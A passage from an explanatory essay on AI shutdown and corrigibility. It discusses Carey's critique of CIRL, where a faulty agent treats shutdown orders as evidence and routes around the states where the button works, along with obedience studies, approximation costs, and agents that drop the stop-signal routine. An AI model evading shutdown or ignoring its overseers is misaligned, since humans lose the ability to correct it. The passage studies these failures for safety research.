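Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent treats it as more evidence about θ. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the instruction, the human can order the safe action, shut down any agent that disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent ignores the human again if it can find a route around the states where the shutdown button works. Carey explains that the earlier theorems about switching off do not cover these cases because they assume the agent has the correct posterior.

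Supporters of the approach had already studied some errors of this kind. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that infers what a human wants from the human's orders with one that follows every order. With a correct model, the first robot does at least as well as the second, and it does better if the human makes mistakes. If its model lacks a feature the human cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than the obedient robot. If its model contains irrelevant extra features, it obeys more often and still does better. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots richer models and erring on the side of obedience. They also suggest treating an early refusal as a sign that the robot's model may be missing something, because a robot that uses the most likely estimate of the human's preferences should almost always obey the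 first order.

This is a good answer to missing features but not to Carey's sign error, which a longer list of features would not correct. An agent could recover from the sign error if its prior included the possibility that the sign was wrong, but someone would have to think of that possibility in advance. Carey objects more generally that checking for some kinds of error leaves the agent exposed to others. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down properly under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary.

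People's cognitive limits make it harder to model how their actions reflect their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of how people actually think, which Russell regards as an open research problem.

### Doubt on limited hardware

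Inferring the true utility also takes computation. To calculate Z(w) exactly, an agent must work out how it would behave under every reward function the designer might have written. With six features and ten possible weights for each, this means solving a million planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations instead. In one, the agent plans once with the written reward in the training environment, then treats the result as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable for any agent, so builders will have to rely on many shortcuts, each of which may introduce its own error. Quantilisers need less computation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related policy in worlds with finitely many states.

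A bounded-optimal agent need not carry out the inference itself. A designer who is unsure of the utility can give each candidate U_i a probability P(U_i), and include in the environments **E**_i a human who behaves as someone with that utility would. The best program l is then the one that maximises

Σ P(U_i) · V_{U_i}(l, M, **E**_i)

This program may respond to corrections by fixed rules, without calculating any probabilities. The designer now does the difficult work in advance and can make mistakes in it, because both the probabilities and the simulated humans have to be right.

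A small machine may also lack the memory for rules that respond to corrections. If the human rarely needs to stop the mail sorter, the routine that responds to the stop signal may be left out to make room for the one that reads smudged digits, as the key detector was. The best program would then not respond to the signal, even though the designer had included it in the environments. The designer can prevent this by building the response into the architecture, where it does not compete with other routines for memory. This fits Carey's argument that shutdown should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on a correct prior or reward function.
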